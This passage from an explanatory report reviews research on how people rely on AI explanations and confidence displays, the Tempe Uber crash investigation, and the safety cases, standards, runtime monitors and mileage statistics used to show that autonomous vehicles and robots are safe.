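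In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice on tutoring, written reasons had the opposite effect, making people more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference. The planted clues may explain the contrast, since a written reason helps if it contains an obvious mistake but can mislead if it merely sounds sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a similar result from 2021 by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not they were right, and people working with the AI did no better than when they saw only its answer and confidence.

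People may also defer to a robot no matter what it tells them about itself. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home-care robot contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to believe the robot, whether it revealed little or much about how it worked. They usually assumed that the person had forgotten or overlooked something.

### Showing people how confident the machine is

A confidence display is easier to read than an explanation, and it should help a supervisor decide when to check more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the same 2024 experiment. About half of the students also saw recommendations labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were perfectly calibrated, with 45 of every 50 "highly confident" recommendations and 30 of every 50 "somewhat confident" ones being correct.

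Students used the labels, but the effects cancelled out, so the labels had no overall effect on accuracy. Students rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the software was somewhat confident and only 64% when it was highly confident, but they also rejected more of the right advice when confidence was lower. An uncertainty monitor is most likely to miss errors made with high confidence, and the students were also less likely to catch these errors.

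Other experiments had better results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of AI support for high-stakes decisions, showing confidence levels significantly improved people's reliance on the AI, while written and visual explanations hardly changed it. In an older study that Tatasciore and colleagues also describe, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots advice from an automated system about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's confidence in each case were less likely to over-rely on it than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

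Robots can also signal uncertainty through movement. According to *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), hesitation, delays and retreats can change how people interpret a robot. These movements could help a co-worker who has no time to read a screen, but a change in how people interpret a robot does not show that they catch more errors.

### Taking over from a car

Drivers have even less time to use an explanation. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a study in which drivers given four seconds' warning before a takeover reacted faster than those given seven, but took over less well. A message meant to save time could use up that time if it takes several seconds to read.

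Short messages can still affect how people drive. *Information vs situation* describes an earlier simulator study of a car that braked automatically and announced this in advance. Drivers drove poorly when the message told them only what the car was doing ("The car is braking"). They drove better, and were happier, when it gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). They drove most safely when they heard both, but they also had more negative feelings, so drivers again did not prefer the message that worked best. The study tested automatic braking, not a full handover from a self-driving car.

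*Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* examined "why" and "how" information in a display projected into the driver's view. The researchers measured where participants looked and what they thought of the display during a seven-second takeover warning. Participants watched recorded video and had no car to control, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have taken over safely.

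### What people want to ask a robot

Explanations might be more useful if they answered the questions people have. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched videos or read reports of robots doing housework. The most common questions, about a fifth, were about details of how the robot carried out the task. People rated questions about how the robot would handle difficult situations and how it made sure its actions were correct as the most important. Questions about why it had done something ranked second-lowest in importance.

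This is a problem for interpretability layers because most of them explain an action the robot has already chosen. Answering "What would you do if a child ran in?" requires a test or a simulation, and a language model without access to either may invent an answer. The ranking might be different after an accident, though. The videos came from public demonstrations, and only a few of the written reports described a failure.

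People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?" by leaving out every reason that applies equally to both. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) discusses such explanations for agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). In one example, software that fetches coffee first picks up its own staff card. A full explanation of why it took the card has six parts, including the fact that a colleague with a coffee machine was out. The explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has only two parts: its own card was available, and it prefers to use that one.

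Winikoff gave 104 people descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or no explanation. Contrastive explanations reliably produced more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed reliably from no explanation. Median trust in the two machines was 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with none, and between 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none.

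People preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, but people may have had a different alternative in mind. Winikoff measured trust and self-rated understanding, so the results don't show whether either kind of explanation would help a supervisor stop a robot in time.

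### What investigators used after the Tempe crash

Investigators explained much of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe without an interpretability layer. The NTSB could see from the car's logs how the software's label for the pedestrian kept changing, but investigators also needed to know how Uber had designed the software before they could understand why those changes mattered.

The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", and it lost an object's tracking history each time the label changed. Investigators found that the design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk (Streetsblog, 2019). Together, these facts explained why the software could not predict the pedestrian's path. A heat map might have shown that the network was responding to the bicycle, but not that the next program would discard the car's record of her movement.

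Fortune (2019) reports that the NTSB released more than 400 pages of reports and supporting documents. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* covered the driving system, and its *Operations Factors Factual Report* covered Uber's safety culture, hiring and training, and the operator's duties. Uber's head of system safety was in the group that worked on the operations report.

Uber also told investigators that its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. This claim resembles a contrastive explanation because it identifies a change that would have altered the outcome. Engineers can check it by running the new software on the recorded sensor data, whereas an explanation the car generates about itself is harder to check.

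The investigation also uncovered facts that no explanation of the car's last six seconds would have contained. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that investigators learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents and found that Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles had met only twice.

Even this evidence did not settle who was to blame. Prosecutors filed no criminal charges against Uber. Green's *Death By Uber 4* disputes the NTSB's decision to put the operator first among the causes, arguing that anyone's attention would have lapsed after the car had completed the same route 72 times without trouble. Both sides can agree about what the software did, but they disagree about how much a company may expect of a person watching a machine that nearly always works.

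### Experiments on blame and mock investigations

A study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, summarised by Winikoff, provides direct evidence that explanations affect judgements of responsibility. People who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than people who received ordinary "why" explanations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the car. The result is promising for contrastive explanations, but the study did not compare them with the logs and design documents that investigators used in Tempe.

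Other researchers have asked what the public expects after a crash. In the "Molly problem", an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly and there are no witnesses. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a survey of 296 people, in which 97% expected the car's software to be aware of the collision and 94% thought it should have stopped the car. They conclude that most people hold the car more responsible. But these answers concern how a car should behave after hitting someone, so a person could give them and still believe that Molly had run into the road.

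Atakishiyev and colleagues also argue that, without witnesses, only an accurate record of the car's actions and explanations could show what caused the crash. They did not test this, and the Tempe investigation suggests that investigators who know the system's design can learn much about the cause from a log without explanations.

The staged accident with powered arm supports, described earlier, is the closest of these studies to a trial of robot-accident investigation. But the device gave participants no explanations, and none of these studies shows whether explanations make investigators' findings more accurate. To test this, researchers could stage several accidents and give some teams only the log and others the log plus the robot's explanations. Some explanations would have to be wrong, to test whether investigators notice the errors or repeat them.

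## What proof do safety standards and regulators ask for?

Most safety standards and regulations for autonomous robots call for the manufacturer to provide a safety case, rather than setting a pass mark for an uncertainty estimate or a fallback. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the new UN rules on automated driving, describes it as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

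### Breaking down one claim

Nobody can test a claim such as "the monitor catches missed pedestrians" until the company making it says what counts as a miss, how many misses the monitor must catch and how quickly.

Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, explain how safety engineers would approach a safety claim. The engineers start with the whole car because, in their view, no technique alone can make a neural network safe. They list the hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian, and decide how rigorously the design must prevent each one. They then write requirements for the network and its monitor. For these, they list the faults that matter, choose a way to detect each one, and design a reaction.

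The list of faults has to be specific. "Missed object" is too broad, because missing a pedestrian and missing a traffic cone have different consequences. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic faults, uses the term "diagnostic coverage" for a monitor's recall, the share of faults it detects.

For a car travelling at up to 15 m/s, the claim might break down like this (the figures are invented):

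| Part of the claim | Requirement | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a miss | No detection of a person in or beside the car's path for 0.3 seconds | Hazard analysis, accident records | A person lying on the road may not fit the definition |
| Detection | An alarm in at least 99% of misses | 300 independent misses, each with an alarm | These misses may not resemble those on the road |
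| Timing | An alarm at least 30 metres before the person | Timed runs on a track | Braking takes longer on a wet road |
| Reaction | The car stops without causing another collision | Closed-loop simulation, track tests | Real drivers behind may react more slowly than simulated ones |
| False alarms | At most one per 1,000 miles | Ordinary driving | Another city may cause more |

Engineers don't normally measure failure rates for software, because a bug produces the same error every time and they can fix it. Standards prescribe careful development and testing instead. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that neural networks behave more like hardware that fails at random, since moving a pedestrian slightly in the image can change the output for no reason an engineer can find. They therefore recommend measuring how often a monitor detects each fault, without trying to establish what a particular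 uncertainty value means.

The comparison has a limit, because hardware usually fails in one car at a time, while a network's errors can affect a whole fleet.

### Standards for road vehicles

Four voluntary standards cover different parts of the safety argument. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, deals with harm from systems that have no fault but don't perform well enough. For example, a network may run exactly as built and still classify the road behind a chain as open. The standard offers a framework for the argument and guidance on reducing the risk. The 2022 edition is still current, and ISO (2026) lists a revision at the working-draft stage as of July 2026.

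ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, takes a similar approach to AI components, from their training data to their behaviour in use. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of a complete automated driving system, including how it reaches a minimal risk condition. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, is the most explicit about the safety case. It lists topics that the case must address, requires an independent assessment, and calls for companies to track indicators that would show if an assumption in the case stopped being true. It doesn't prescribe a particular kind of monitor.

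### Rules for approving driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved two versions of its rules on automated driving. The first is a global technical regulation, and Autocrypt explains that countries can write it into their own law whether they approve vehicles before sale or let manufacturers certify them. The second, UN Regulation No. 185, lets countries recognise each other's approvals. It is still a draft and, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026.

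The global regulation does not bind countries automatically. Each country follows its own process and gives written notice if it cannot adopt the text, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the regulation into law, but expects it to influence American regulators.

Sidley's account of the January 2026 draft lists requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". A manufacturer also needs a safety case, an audited safety management system, credible tests, a data recorder and monitoring after the cars go on sale. The draft sets no numerical performance limits and mandates no particular technology, so a manufacturer need not use uncertainty estimation.

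Consumer Reports (2026) supports much of this but warns that a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It wants independent experts or the regulator to check the claims. It also objects that the draft compares the software with a "competent and careful human driver" without giving a way to measure whether the two are equally safe.

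The EU already has more detailed approval rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). As first published, they require a car to recognise when it reaches the edge of its operational design domain, diagnose its own faults, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if it can no longer drive. During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², unless the failure is severe. A March 2026 amendment added provisions for automated valet parking and removed limits on how many vehicles could be approved per manufacturer, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

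The EU rules distinguish faults from poor performance by a working system, and give "false/missed detection" as an example of the latter. A car must detect its own faults, but for missed detections the manufacturer only has to show, by any method it chooses, that they do not pose an unreasonable risk. A malfunction monitor like the one in the Cruise car, which did not check for wrong outputs from working parts, could therefore help meet the fault-detection requirement but do little to show that the risk from missed detections is acceptable under the rules.

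The recorder must log 17 kinds of event, including collisions, requests to a remote operator and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre. Each entry must include a time, a position and, "as appropriate", a reason. That reason could be a short code such as "sensor failure", so the rule does not require an interpretability layer.

### Rules for other robots, aircraft and transparency

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves driverless cars mostly to vehicle law, but it can apply to AI that performs a safety function in other machines. High-risk systems must log events automatically, provide enough information for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and allow human oversight. The Act mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust. For AI built into products, these duties were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed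 postponing them to August 2028.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers many industrial and mobile robots. It requires that a supervisor be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely or move it to a safe state. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within their defined task and space. They must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Some safety components that use machine learning also need an outside assessment.

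Non-binding guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for an uncertainty monitor. In its 2024 concept paper for systems that assist or work with people, EASA expects developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they have shown the system works. It also expects them to monitor outputs, record the results and provide explanations suited to the people who need them.

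IEEE 7001, a voluntary transparency standard from 2021, defines levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. At level 3 for users, a robot can answer "Why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "What would you do if...?". The level 4 question matches the questions about difficult situations that people rated most important in the study of household robots. But a robot could meet either level with a plausible but unfaithful answer, unless an assessor also tests how the robot produces it.

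| Document | Uncertainty monitoring | Fallback | Recording or explanation | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Optional | One way to reduce risk | Monitoring in use | Argument that the remaining risk is reasonable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Optional | Left to the vehicle's design | Explanation optional | Argument about the AI component |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Optional | Covered in detail | Monitoring in use | Design, test and safety evidence |
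| UL 4600 | Method left open | The case must cover it | Data for safety indicators | Independently assessed safety case |
| UN driving rules | Method left open | Required | Recording required | Safety case, audit, tests, monitoring in use |
| EU car approval | Required for faults and operating limits, method open | Required | Recording required | Documents, audit, tests, reports from use |
| EU AI Act | Not specified | One way to achieve robustness | Logs and usable information required | Conformity assessment |
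| EU Machinery Regulation | Not specified | Remote stop or safe state for mobile machines | Recording required for some machines | Conformity assessment, sometimes by an outside body |
| EASA guidance | Input and output monitoring expected | Depends on the safety assessment | Both expected | Evidence on training, safety and explanation |
| IEEE 7001 | Not covered | Not covered | Both, at chosen levels | Evidence that the system meets each level |

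### A landing monitor borrowed from satellite navigation

Engineers can strengthen a safety case by adapting a monitor they already trust. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) did this for an aircraft that uses a camera to work out its position during landing.

They started from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which checks satellite navigation. A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock. With a fifth, it can check whether all the signals are consistent with one position, which they usually aren't if one is faulty.

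The landing system uses the four corners of the runway in place of satellites:

1. A network finds the corners in the camera image. It gives each of the eight coordinates a standard deviation σ, learned with the Gaussian loss described earlier.
2. The software knows where the real corners are. It calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the image, giving less weight to uncertain coordinates.
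3. It works out where the corners should appear from that position, and compares them with the network's output.
4. It adds up the squared differences, each divided by σ², and raises an alarm if the total is too large.

The aircraft's position and orientation take six numbers, so eight coordinates leave two to spare for the check. If the errors follow the predicted bell curves, the chance that a correct image exceeds a threshold t is:

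false-alarm rate = e^(−t/2)

A threshold of 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. At 30 images a second, that would be about one false alarm every three seconds, so a practical system would need to use a higher threshold or combine several images.

Valentin and colleagues used a public collection of runway images, with 10,093 for training and 1,261 for validation. The network they used for the monitor placed the corners with an average error of 0.8 pixels. Its uncertainty estimates were well calibrated but slightly too low, and they suggest increasing each σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without this correction, the 1% false-alarm rate would rise to about 4%.

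The test of the monitor recreated a mistake the network had made, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, by applying the same shift to all the validation images. The monitor's totals for the shifted images were clearly separate from those for the normal ones. This is good evidence that the monitor can detect one kind of fault, but no detection or false-alarm rate is reported at a chosen threshold.

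The check can expose an error that the network makes with high confidence. Its main weakness, which Valentin and colleagues acknowledge, is that it cannot detect a fault when the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated. For example, if the network picked out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners could fit together perfectly and the aircraft would line up with the wrong runway.

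They also recommend slightly overstating the uncertainty, σ, to keep the monitor sensitive to faults. But in their formula a larger σ makes the total smaller, so overstating it makes the monitor less sensitive. A safety case would have to justify σ as carefully as the threshold.

The test used images already cropped around the runway and did not include a fallback, such as breaking off the landing. The researchers present the work as a step towards meeting EASA's guidance, but say it addresses only a fraction of the requirements.

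### How many miles without a death?

Road testing seems to avoid these difficulties because it measures safety directly. But deaths are so rare that it takes an enormous distance to say much about them. If a fleet has an average of r deaths per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, a company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below:

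3/n

NHTSA estimated the US traffic death rate for 2024 at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. To show that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need to drive them 250 million miles without a death. If the US rate were 1.1, it would need about 270 million miles. With one death during the test, the requirement would rise from 250 million miles to about 395 million. Showing that the cars are ten times safer would take 2.5 billion miles without a death.

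Waymo's analysis covers 270 million miles, so a large fleet can now drive such distances. But the 3/n rule applies only if nobody died and the software and mix of roads stayed the same. A company that updates its software every few weeks has driven far fewer miles with the current version.

The EU rules suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure. At an average of 30 mph, this is about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the US rate. To show that its cars meet the target through driving tests alone, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,000 cars more than three years of running day and night.

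### Simulation, fault injection and staged tests

A safety case can reduce the test distance needed by splitting the claim into two parts. Suppose a company wants to show that missed pedestrians cause less than one serious collision per 100 million miles. It could show that dangerous misses happen less than once per million miles, and that the monitor and fallback fail in less than 1% of them. By the 3/n rule, the first part requires 3 million miles without a dangerous miss, and the second requires 300 dangerous misses without a monitor or fallback failure.

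Collecting the 300 misses on the road, at one per million miles, would take 300 million miles, the same distance needed to prove the whole claim directly. Engineers therefore have to create the misses artificially, and the argument then depends on how closely these resemble real ones.

In fault injection, engineers cause a failure on purpose. They might delete a pedestrian from the detector's output, blank a camera or delay a message, then check whether the alarm sounds and the car stops. The shifted runway corners are another example. These tests can show that the safeguards are connected and fast enough, but only for the faults that engineers think to inject. If they delete pedestrians only from clear images, they will not learn what happens when glare disables both the detector and its monitor.

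Simulation can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times with different speeds, weather and traffic. But a million simulated crossings without a collision are evidence of a low collision rate in the real world only if the simulated sensors, brakes and people behave enough like real ones. Both the UN and EU rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible.

The number of scenarios is also a poor measure of how much a test covers. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring coverage by the objects, positions, movements and conditions in the scenes. They warn that language models, which some researchers use to write scenarios, can produce impossible ones. An older measure, the share of a network's units that the tests activate, is only weakly linked to finding defects.

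Staged tests use a real car on a closed track, often with a dummy as the pedestrian. They include the real brakes, tyres and delays that a simulator only approximates. Under the EU rules, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h in town must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. But staged tests are slow and cover only situations that engineers can foresee and arrange. A run of twenty successful tests is compatible with a failure rate of about 14%.

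Monitoring after release can show whether the assumptions behind these tests hold on public roads. Consumer Reports wants companies' incident reports to state whether the car had left its operational design domain, started a fallback or used remote assistance, and to include the miles driven. Regulators could then compare the rate of such incidents with the rate given in the safety case.
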